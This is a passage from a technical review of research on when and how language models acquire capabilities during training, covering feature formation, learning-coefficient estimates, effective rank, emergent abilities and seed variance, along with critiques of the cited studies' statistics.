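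Forecasting when a particular feature will form is harder. Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features and found that complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for a few known types. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This matches the order in which the two kinds of attention head must form, but the induction features appeared much later than Pythia's induction heads, which form at around step 1,000. Ge and colleagues applied the crosscoder to one middle layer and used a strict definition of an induction feature, so the two dates may mark different stages of the same development.

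Ge and colleagues also tested how features affect performance on subject-verb agreement. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the phrase "near the desk" and where it ends. Different features in this later group contributed most at different points in training, so the model kept the ability while the features supporting it changed. Removing a few dozen features at a checkpoint was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. Like other ablations, these tests don't show that the model would have learned agreement earlier if the features had formed earlier.

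Features can also keep changing after accuracy on a task has levelled off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found this by comparing early and late Pythia checkpoints. Features for particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", gave way to features for whole groups of words, such as nouns derived from verbs.

### Do different models learn skills in the same order?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* is the broadest test of whether different models acquire skills in the same order. It proposes that models follow an "implicit curriculum" even though nobody arranges their training data by difficulty. The test uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models come from four families and have 410 million to 13 billion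 parameters. A model counts as having acquired a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold, which is 80% in the main comparison.

All the models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. Changing letter case came next, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder reasoning and multi-step arithmetic came last, if the models learned them at all. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for two models with 7 billion parameters, one trained on code-heavy text and the other on ordinary text.

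The paper reports this mean for 45 pairs of models, although the nine models it describes make only 36 pairs. The table of correlations contains a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the difference. Leaving it out barely changes the mean, which becomes 0.82. The paper's appendix uses 36 pairs and gives a mean of 0.86 for a 50% threshold. If a model has to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, the mean is 0.79.

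The order depends much more on the type of threshold. When the researchers dated each task by when a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the mean correlation fell to 0.53, and for Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-13B it was only 0.09. They suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best accuracy is 10% passes at 5%. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but it means the finding covers only the order in which models become able to do the tasks. The order in which they improve relative to their own limits is less similar across models.

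Three other details make the agreement less precise than it looks:

- The checkpoints are too far apart to date early changes, as the first section noted. The paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.
- Tasks that a model never learned share last place. Most models never learned to spell their answers backwards, which 12 of the composite tasks require. Shared failures like these probably raise the correlation without showing that models learn anything in the same order.
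- Composite tasks usually came no earlier than their parts, but this held in only 54 of the 76 cases the paper counts, and a tie counted as a success. In three cases the composite came before both parts. All three involved giving a first letter, where the simple version may have been harder because its example asks about a whole sentence rather than one word.

One run's order would still have been useful for forecasting a new model's order, especially if the two models were of similar size and generation. OLMo-2-7B's order correlated at 0.93 with OLMo-2-13B's, while Pythia-410M's correlated with it at only 0.64. However, the study compared finished runs in pairs and didn't test an order fixed in advance on a new model.

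### Predicting one learning curve from others

The same study also tried to predict the full learning curve of a composite task without using any of its accuracy scores. It represents each task by a vector, which is normally the model's average internal activity just before it answers a prompt correctly. Tasks with similar vectors should have similar learning curves. For a held-out task, the method (kernel ridge regression) gives every other task a weight that depends on how similar the vectors are, then combines the other tasks' accuracies:

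predicted accuracy at step t = w₁ × accuracy of task 1 at t + w₂ × accuracy of task 2 at t + …

The weights stay the same throughout the run. If only two tasks had weights, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model's accuracies on them at some checkpoint were 50% and 20%, the prediction would be 38%.

The researchers did this for 26 composite tasks, after discarding those whose accuracy hardly ever moved from zero. The mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which measures their shape and ignores their height. A prediction of 20%, 40% and 60% for true values of 10%, 20% and 30% would score a perfect 1. The average error in percentage points is therefore just as important, and it changed much more when the researchers allowed only simple tasks as predictors:

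| Model | R², all tasks | R², simple tasks only | Error, all tasks | Error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 13.6 | 19.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 7.9 | 21.5 |
| Average of nine models | 0.75 | 0.69 | 10.5 | 24.0 |

Without other composite tasks, the error more than doubled, but the shape of the curves was only slightly harder to predict, and R² rose for two of the nine models. The researchers conclude that composite tasks share a difficulty that their parts don't have, presumably that of combining operations. A model that can translate "hello" and write in capitals may still fail to do both at once, so curves for the separate skills would overestimate its accuracy on the combined task.

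The method successfully reconstructs a task's accuracy during training, but a developer couldn't have used it to forecast that accuracy. Predicting a task's accuracy at a given step requires the other tasks' accuracies at that same step of the same run. The method also builds the held-out task's vector from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task at some checkpoint. A developer could use the method to avoid testing every task at every checkpoint. A forecast would require taking the weights from an earlier run and extrapolating the other tasks' curves, and the study doesn't test either of these steps.

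### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

A language model's loss curve usually looks smooth, even if the model acquires many skills one after another, because each skill affects only a small share of the text. Suppose a model suddenly learns a rule that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.002. Hundreds of such drops at different times look like steady improvement. In *Hidden breakthroughs in language model training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found that such sudden gains are common and that the average loss obscures them.

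The learning curves that Chang and colleagues recorded for a million individual tokens support this. The loss on one token in one context often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across the five training runs. The models learned more frequent tokens earlier, with less variation between runs, and were less likely to forget them, which made the learning curves for these tokens easier to forecast.

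Models with the same final average loss can still differ greatly in skill. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They compared it with a model trained first on bracket-matching languages instead. Both finished with the same perplexity, 11.07 (perplexity is derived from the average loss). But on 17 tasks taken from the implicit-curriculum study, the logic-trained model averaged 87% and the other 80%. A model trained only on ordinary text reached 77%, and it needed 36 billion more tokens of text than the logic-trained model to reach an average of 80%. Training on other data before ordinary text can therefore change how soon a model acquires these skills, even if their order is fairly stable. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether it also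 changes the order.

### When does a model know a fact?

Frequency also affects how models learn facts, as seen in the larger Pythia models late in training. But when a model is found to know a particular fact depends on how the researcher asks about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from pretraining to the end of post-training, and tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

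Suppose a model can already complete "The capital of France is" and can answer multiple-choice questions about other countries. If it stored the fact once for every purpose, it should also pick Paris from a list. In 48% of 1,031 such tests, the model still could not use the fact in the second format at the expected checkpoint. The figure was 50% in a model with 32 billion parameters.

These percentages probably overstate how separate the formats are. Elhelo and colleagues treated the model as competent in a format once it reliably knew a quarter of the facts there, so many failures may only show that it was still learning the format. They also counted a fact that arrived one checkpoint late as a failure. But another statistical test suggests that the formats are partly separate. In the finished model, 23% of the variation in performance came from particular combinations of fact and format,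 after accounting for how well known the fact was and how hard the format was.

They then looked for the components behind each combination in other finished models. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling a small set of neurons and attention heads reduced accuracy on a country's official language in one format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. They had trained the search to find sets with this selective effect, so the result shows that the formats can be separated, but not that the model shares nothing between them.

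Facts that the model first learned in formats where it had to produce the answer generally became available in the other formats too, while facts it first showed in formats such as multiple choice often did not. A correct multiple-choice answer at some checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model will soon be able to state the fact unprompted. Similarly, a method for removing knowledge that targets a fact in one format may leave it intact in the others.

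## What do measurements of geometry show that the loss curve hides?

A smooth average loss can hide sudden gains in individual skills. Researchers can find these gains by testing each skill separately, but only if they know which skills to test. They can also look for changes from checkpoint to checkpoint in a general property of the network, such as the shape of the loss surface around the current weights or the number of directions that the network's internal activity uses.

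### Many weights, one function

The loss surface gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. A network with two layers and one weight in each, a and b, outputs a × b × x. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same output for every x, so the best loss lies along a curve of settings instead of at one point. Larger networks have many more redundancies like this. For example, two neurons can swap places without changing the output. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes a singular model, very roughly, as one in which different weights can produce the same function, and virtually every neural network is singular. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to explain how such models learn from data.

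Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ (lambda). This measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the required loss gets closer to the best possible. Leaving out a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

volume of settings within ε of the best loss ≈ c × ε^λ

If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the acceptable range of w becomes 100 times narrower in a direction where the loss rises as w², and that direction contributes ½ to λ. Where the loss rises as w⁴, the range becomes only 10 times narrower, and the direction contributes ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. When the loss rises quadratically in all d weights, λ is d/2, so λ is something like half the number of weights that a solution effectively uses. The local learning coefficient is λ for the neighbourhood of one solution.

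*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls λ a measure of how broad a basin in the loss surface is. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) advise against thinking of λ this way in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Making a quadratic valley ten times wider changes c but not λ.

### When the more complex solution wins

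Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it according to how well each setting explains the data. The result is called the posterior. After n examples, a region of settings whose best average loss is L has a posterior weight of roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of settings within about 1/n of that loss. By the formula above, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

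free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to ln n, so the posterior can favour a simple but inaccurate solution at small n and a more accurate, complex one at larger n. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 10 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, at about n = 9,100.

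| Examples, n | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher λ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | overwhelmingly for the simple solution |
| 8,000 | 80 | 89.9 | 19,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91.2 | about even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | 2,700 to 1 for the accurate solution |

The terms change gradually, but the preferred solution changes abruptly.

Theorists can calculate the loss and λ exactly for some very small networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network with 18 adjustable numbers that compresses six inputs into two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free,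 which adds 3 × ½ to λ. The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples, but the terms it omits could change that number considerably when there are so few examples.

### Estimating λ near a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at a checkpoint and take a series of small steps through the space of weights. Each step combines the gradient of the loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. They then measure how much higher the loss is, on average, at the points visited:

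estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

β controls how strongly the loss guides the sampler. If many nearby parameter values are almost as good as the checkpoint's, the sampler easily reaches low losses and the estimate is small. For a language model with about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took around 200 GPU-hours in total.

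The sampler's estimate diverges if the steps are too large and doesn't converge before the chain ends if they are too small. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler moves to weights with lower loss and no longer measures the neighbourhood it started in. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier in the same run.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two transformers. One was the language model, which had two layers of attention and no MLPs. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in the prompt. They marked a boundary wherever the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the network between the boundaries. The language model's training split into five stages:

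| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions approached the frequencies of word pairs |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | The model began to use position, and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | From 17,000 | No clear change found |

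The order was already known from other studies of language models, but here the researchers found the boundaries without measuring word pairs or induction. Unlike Nanda's progress measures, λ can be measured without first knowing the algorithm, though researchers still have to work out what each change in λ means.

The regression model gives a clearer example of what the loss hides. During its second stage, which ended at around step 40,000, it learned to use the examples in the prompt. Over the next 280,000 steps, its predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs. Meanwhile λ fell, and many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that these weights account for part of the fall in λ. Ordinary measures of curvature detected only one of the model's four stage boundaries, but the first two were also clearly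 visible in the loss.

Hoogland and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and leave it to future work to establish a causal connection, despite the word "drives" in their title. They also acknowledge that the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve flat.

A single λ for the whole network doesn't show where in the network a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimated λ for one attention head at a time in the same kind of language model, letting only that head's weights vary. The curves for different heads started out alike and then diverged. By the end of training, heads that carried out a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values than heads that had memorised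 many particular sequences. A second refinement measures λ on a chosen kind of text, which helps to show what each head has specialised in.

### Why a general solution can come first

The free-energy formula may explain why some networks first learn a general in-context method and later replace it with a memorised one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using the regression task from Raventós and colleagues. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on collections of one to 32,768 linear rules, and on an unlimited supply of rules.

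They reasoned that memorising a few rules is both simpler and more accurate than the general method, ridge regression, so a network should go straight to memorising. With more rules, memorising is still more accurate but no longer simpler, so the network should approach ridge regression first and move away from it later. With very many rules, the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends. The networks behaved in these three ways. Those trained on 16 to 128 rules came close to ridge regression and then turned away, and those trained on 362 or more stayed with it.

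Panwar and colleagues had already reported the detour through ridge regression, so this part of the account is an explanation after the fact. The theory's implications for λ were a better test, since the estimates could have contradicted them. The theory implied that the λ of the memorising networks should grow with the number of rules and overtake that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour begins. Both happened, but above 32 rules the λ of the memorising networks stopped growing, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. They suggest that these networks may have only partly approximated the ideal memorising solution.

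Two other results fit less well. The formula implies that networks should always end up memorising, yet the networks with many rules never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between Bayesian and gradient learning as possible reasons. Given Wurgaft's longer runs, too little training is plausibly part of the answer. The trade-off also doesn't account for grokking, where the later solution is the simpler one. Describing grokking requires the smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

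### Predicting the response to new data

Susceptibilities extend this approach from describing a network to estimating how it would respond if its training data changed. The name comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes in a weak external field. *Structural Inference* (2025) treats the posterior as the material and a small shift in the data as the field.

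Let φ be some quantity that depends on the weights, such as a measure of one attention head's complexity. Let ΔL be the change in loss that results from moving a little way towards a new mixture of data. Up to a constant factor,

susceptibility of φ = −covariance(φ, ΔL)

A researcher can compute the covariance over weights sampled near the existing checkpoint, without retraining. For example, if samples with higher φ also tend to have lower loss on code, adding code to the data should raise φ. With the right choice of φ, the susceptibility is a kind of rate of change of λ.

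*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to cluster tokens in context by how they affect the 32 components of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters. The same method still found 288 clusters when Gaussian noise around the checkpoint replaced the sampler's output, though the susceptibilities of different components were then much more alike. The sampler therefore contributes information, but a large number of clusters is not by itself evidence that the method has found the network's structure.

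*Patterning* (2026) proposes running the method in reverse, by choosing a change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) adapts this to reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning, where the data are people's preferences between answers. A susceptibility is a true forecast if researchers calculate it before retraining on the altered data. Because it is a linear approximation, it should be most reliable for small changes.

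### Does a theory of Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent?

Everything so far depends on the posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and has no direct access to the volume of good settings around it. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to stages in ordinary training is a conjecture.

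One reply is that noisy gradient descent resembles sampling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out assumptions under which the weights eventually behave like samples from a version of the posterior whose temperature rises with the learning rate. These assumptions include small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that changes slowly as the weights move. However, a real run may stop or get stuck long before the weights behave this way. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) found good agreement between a Bayesian theory of copying heads and networks trained with Adam, but it excluded runs that had got stuck in poor solutions.

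Another reply looks for a direct mechanism. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that gradient descent with added noise and a small learning rate is pulled towards more singular solutions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near them, though there is little reason in advance to expect this of gradient methods. The result assumes a kind of smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

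A more modest answer is that λ can be justified as a measurement without claiming that training is Bayesian. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model. Sampling from that model then probes the weights that gradient descent has produced. This doesn't justify using free energy to predict where training will go next, which would require some principle that connects training steps to n.

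λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints are nowhere near one. Hoogland and colleagues say it is surprising that the method works there at all, and call the explanation an open problem. They got stable estimates by pulling the sampler strongly enough towards the checkpoint. In their tests, the sampler's batch size hardly mattered, and neither did the size of its dataset above some threshold. A stricter definition of the loss did not change the order of the checkpoints by λ. A rise or fall in λ under fixed settings is therefore easier to trust than its absolute value, or than a comparison between studies with different settings. Model size is another limitation, as *From Global to Local* (2025) reports uses of the method in language models of up to 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

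### Has anyone predicted a stage?

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened. The closest thing to a successful forecast would have been that a model's stages recur when it is trained with new seeds. In Hoogland's language model, the first four stages appeared in all five seeds, though the last stage split into further stages in three of them. The regression model's five stages recurred with very little variation.

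Forecasting a stage within a single run is harder, partly because researchers can confirm that a curve has levelled off only after seeing what follows, and a plateau doesn't indicate which structure will form next. The free-energy formula could in principle give the timing, but it requires the loss and λ of the next solution, which researchers usually measure in a network that has already reached it. Hoogland and colleagues did find an earlier sign of induction heads. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the circuit began to read from and write to the same parts of the network's activity, before any measurable change in attention patterns or output. But they found this in the heads' weights, and they used the finished circuit to identify which heads to examine.

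Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked directly at λ for an early signal in a 405,000-parameter transformer learning eight tasks at once. λ gave no distinct signal before the model acquired a task. The paper is inconsistent about how λ did behave. Its text describes an early peak and a continuous decline, but a figure caption describes a rise in step with accuracy. Billa suggests that λ performed poorly because it combines tasks at different stages of development. The result is therefore weak evidence against a version of λ refined for each task.

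### How many directions a representation uses

Billa's main measurement concerns the network's internal activity instead of its weights. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which that activity is spread. To compute it, a researcher collects the activity for many inputs in a matrix, finds the matrix's singular values, and divides each by their sum to get proportions p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

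effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions have equal proportions, the effective rank is 4. Proportions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, and proportions of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

Billa reports that Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the spread of activity in Pythia models and found three phases. In the warm-up phase, the representations collapse into few directions. They then expand in the entropy-seeking phase, which is named for the higher entropy of a more even spread. In the compression-seeking phase, they contract again. Billa notes that Li, Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether changes in geometry come before new abilities.

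To test that, Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. A model counted as having acquired a task once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints. At every size and on every task, effective rank collapsed within the first 1,000 steps and later recovered. It fell most in the layers nearest the output. For the three tasks Billa calls hard (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the collapse always came before the model acquired the task. At the middle level of difficulty, models acquired these tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900.

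Billa states in the first version of the paper, which dates from February 2026 and covered five model sizes, that the result is not a prediction tool. The main reason is that the collapse happens on every task, and so early that anything the model learns after step 1,000 necessarily comes after it. Billa also classed tasks as easy if models learned them during this early period and hard if they learned them later, so the collapse was almost certain to come before learning on every hard task. Effective rank during the collapse separated hard tasks from easy ones 93% of the time, but within either group it predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

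Billa still holds that effective rank indicates whether a model will gain an ability, even if it doesn't indicate when. The Pythia results cast doubt on this too. On a logical deduction task, effective rank in the 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. The 410-million-parameter model had a very similar collapse in effective rank, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. The two collapses alone gave no reason to expect different outcomes.

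The geometry itself did carry over between model sizes. Billa ranked seven sets of test prompts by effective rank and found nearly the same order in Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, with a correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. Measurements of the small model could therefore have predicted much of this pattern in a model 17 times as large. Some of the agreement may come from the prompts, though. The sets ranged from 16 to 200 examples, and a small or uniform set limits how high the effective rank can be in a model of any size.

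## Are sudden capabilities real, and how much of their arrival is chance?

In Billa's measurements, two Pythia models of different sizes had similar internal geometry, but only the larger one became fairly good at logical deduction. Researchers have reported many abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. They disagree about whether these abilities arrive suddenly as models grow, or whether the tests make gradual progress look sudden.

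### Does the scoring create the jump?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if only large models have it, and argues that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same kind of architecture but 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

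Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) reply in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with model size. If a test accepts an answer only when all L tokens are correct, and errors are independent, the success rate is p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens:

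| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

If we count only fully correct answers, the ability seems to appear almost from nothing, but counting wrong tokens in the same outputs shows steady progress. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At an accuracy of 0.80 per token, a 50-question test would record no fully correct answers more than half the time.

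Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When answers had four or five digits, exact accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact accuracy was above chance. In published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps involved one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities it gave to each option, the model's jumps disappeared.

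### What a change of measure leaves unexplained

This is a good reason to distrust a jump in exact accuracy on long answers. But Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that large models cannot have emergent abilities. And their 92% figure counts the measures on which people reported jumps, so it doesn't show how many abilities would look abrupt on every reasonable measure.

Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem with exact match. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They point out that this improvement doesn't show the model size at which scores will start to rise. Schaeffer's smooth curves have the same limitation, because they describe existing models and don't forecast new ones.

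Some jumps also seem to persist when performance is measured differently. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that discontinuities remain on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, even continuous scores began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

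Abrupt changes within a single training run are harder to attribute to scoring. When induction heads form, the loss curve has a bump, and attention heads start attending to different tokens. Researchers can see both changes without setting a pass mark.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain how sudden abilities and a smooth loss curve can coexist. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful pieces first. How often each piece is useful follows a power law, so the kth piece helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If every piece lowers the loss equally where it applies, then after n pieces

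loss ≈ lowest possible loss + constant × n^(−α)

With α = 0.4, the value in the main experiment, the first piece is useful about 25 times as often as the tenth. Learning ten times as many pieces removes about 60% of the remaining avoidable loss. If each piece takes up the same number of weights, the network must be ten times as large to do this. If the time to learn a piece is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, training must also run for about 25 times as many steps.

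They tested this on a mixture of 500 parity problems like those in the hidden-progress experiments, with some problems much more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different problems, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the formula predicts. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built its assumptions into the data.

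The evidence from language models is weaker. Across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved over several sizes depend on several quanta, and admit that treating learning as smooth might be simpler. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights the gradient would change, hoping that each group would correspond to one skill. The theory implied that group size should fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the test could hardly have ruled the theory out.

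In principle, a researcher could use this theory to forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Michaud and colleagues suggest this but don't try it. Usefulness alone may not determine the order in which skills are learned, because some skills depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, networks learn skills one after another, which seems to fit published scaling laws better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the original idea, deriving from it a scaling law in which model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn.

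### Skills that multiply

An ability that combines several skills can appear late and suddenly even if each skill improves gradually. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The models trained on some combinations of shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), and then had to generate others. They learned combinations that differed from the training images in one attribute before those that differed in two.

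A correct image needs the right shape, colour and size, so the overall success rate is roughly the product of the three individual rates. If shape and colour are already at 0.95 and size rises from 0.1 to 0.9, overall success rises from 0.09 to 0.81. Someone who tests only the combination sees little success until the slowest skill improves.

This is almost the same calculation as for the 20-token answer, with skills in place of tokens. Okawa and colleagues define their accuracy score as a product of three probabilities, one for each attribute, so part of the sharpness comes from the scoring. But a response with one wrong attribute is still wrong, such as a small red triangle when the request was for a small blue one. A forecaster can also track the product before the combination works. Forecasts based on it could be too optimistic for language models, because combining operations seemed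 to be a difficulty of its own for them in the implicit-curriculum study.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A model may also have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and asked them for small blue ones. Early in training, the models produced images resembling one of the classes they had trained on.

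The researchers tried two other ways to get the right image from each checkpoint. In one, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). In the other, they strengthened the components for particular concepts, such as blue, in the model's internal activity. Both methods worked from about step 6,000 in all five seeds. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded at around step 8,000 and others never did. Neither method worked well much before step 6,000, so they were probably bringing out an ability that the model had just acquired.

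In a test with photographs of faces, changing the model's internal activity began to produce images of a woman wearing a hat at about 500,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million. A forecast based on ordinary prompts would have underestimated what the model could do.

In the experiment with circles, the seed had little effect on when the ability formed but a large effect on when, or whether, ordinary prompts revealed it. This suggests capabilities may sometimes be easier to forecast than behaviour, though the evidence comes from five runs on very simple images. Park and colleagues also found that the ability formed suddenly even inside the network. By contrast, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful internal features built up gradually before its models suddenly mastered a task.

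### Same configuration, different outcomes

Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each model size, and they acknowledged that some of their sharp drops might be due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked at this possibility in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training hundreds of small transformers, with only the seed differing between models of the same size. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The 200 runs at each size often fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger.

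A made-up example shows how this can produce a sudden jump. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%:

| Model | Successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common score jumps between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trained one model of each size would see a single upward jump 54% of the time, but would see it between those two sizes only 23% of the time. In the cases without a single upward jump, the score would go up and down or not change at all.

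The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, each answer's highest loss on any token. The successful group appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which suggests a minimum size. Most runs still failed at that size, so one failed run can mislead us about what a model of that size can learn. Larger models don't always succeed more often. On a counting task, average accuracy fell as models grew over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

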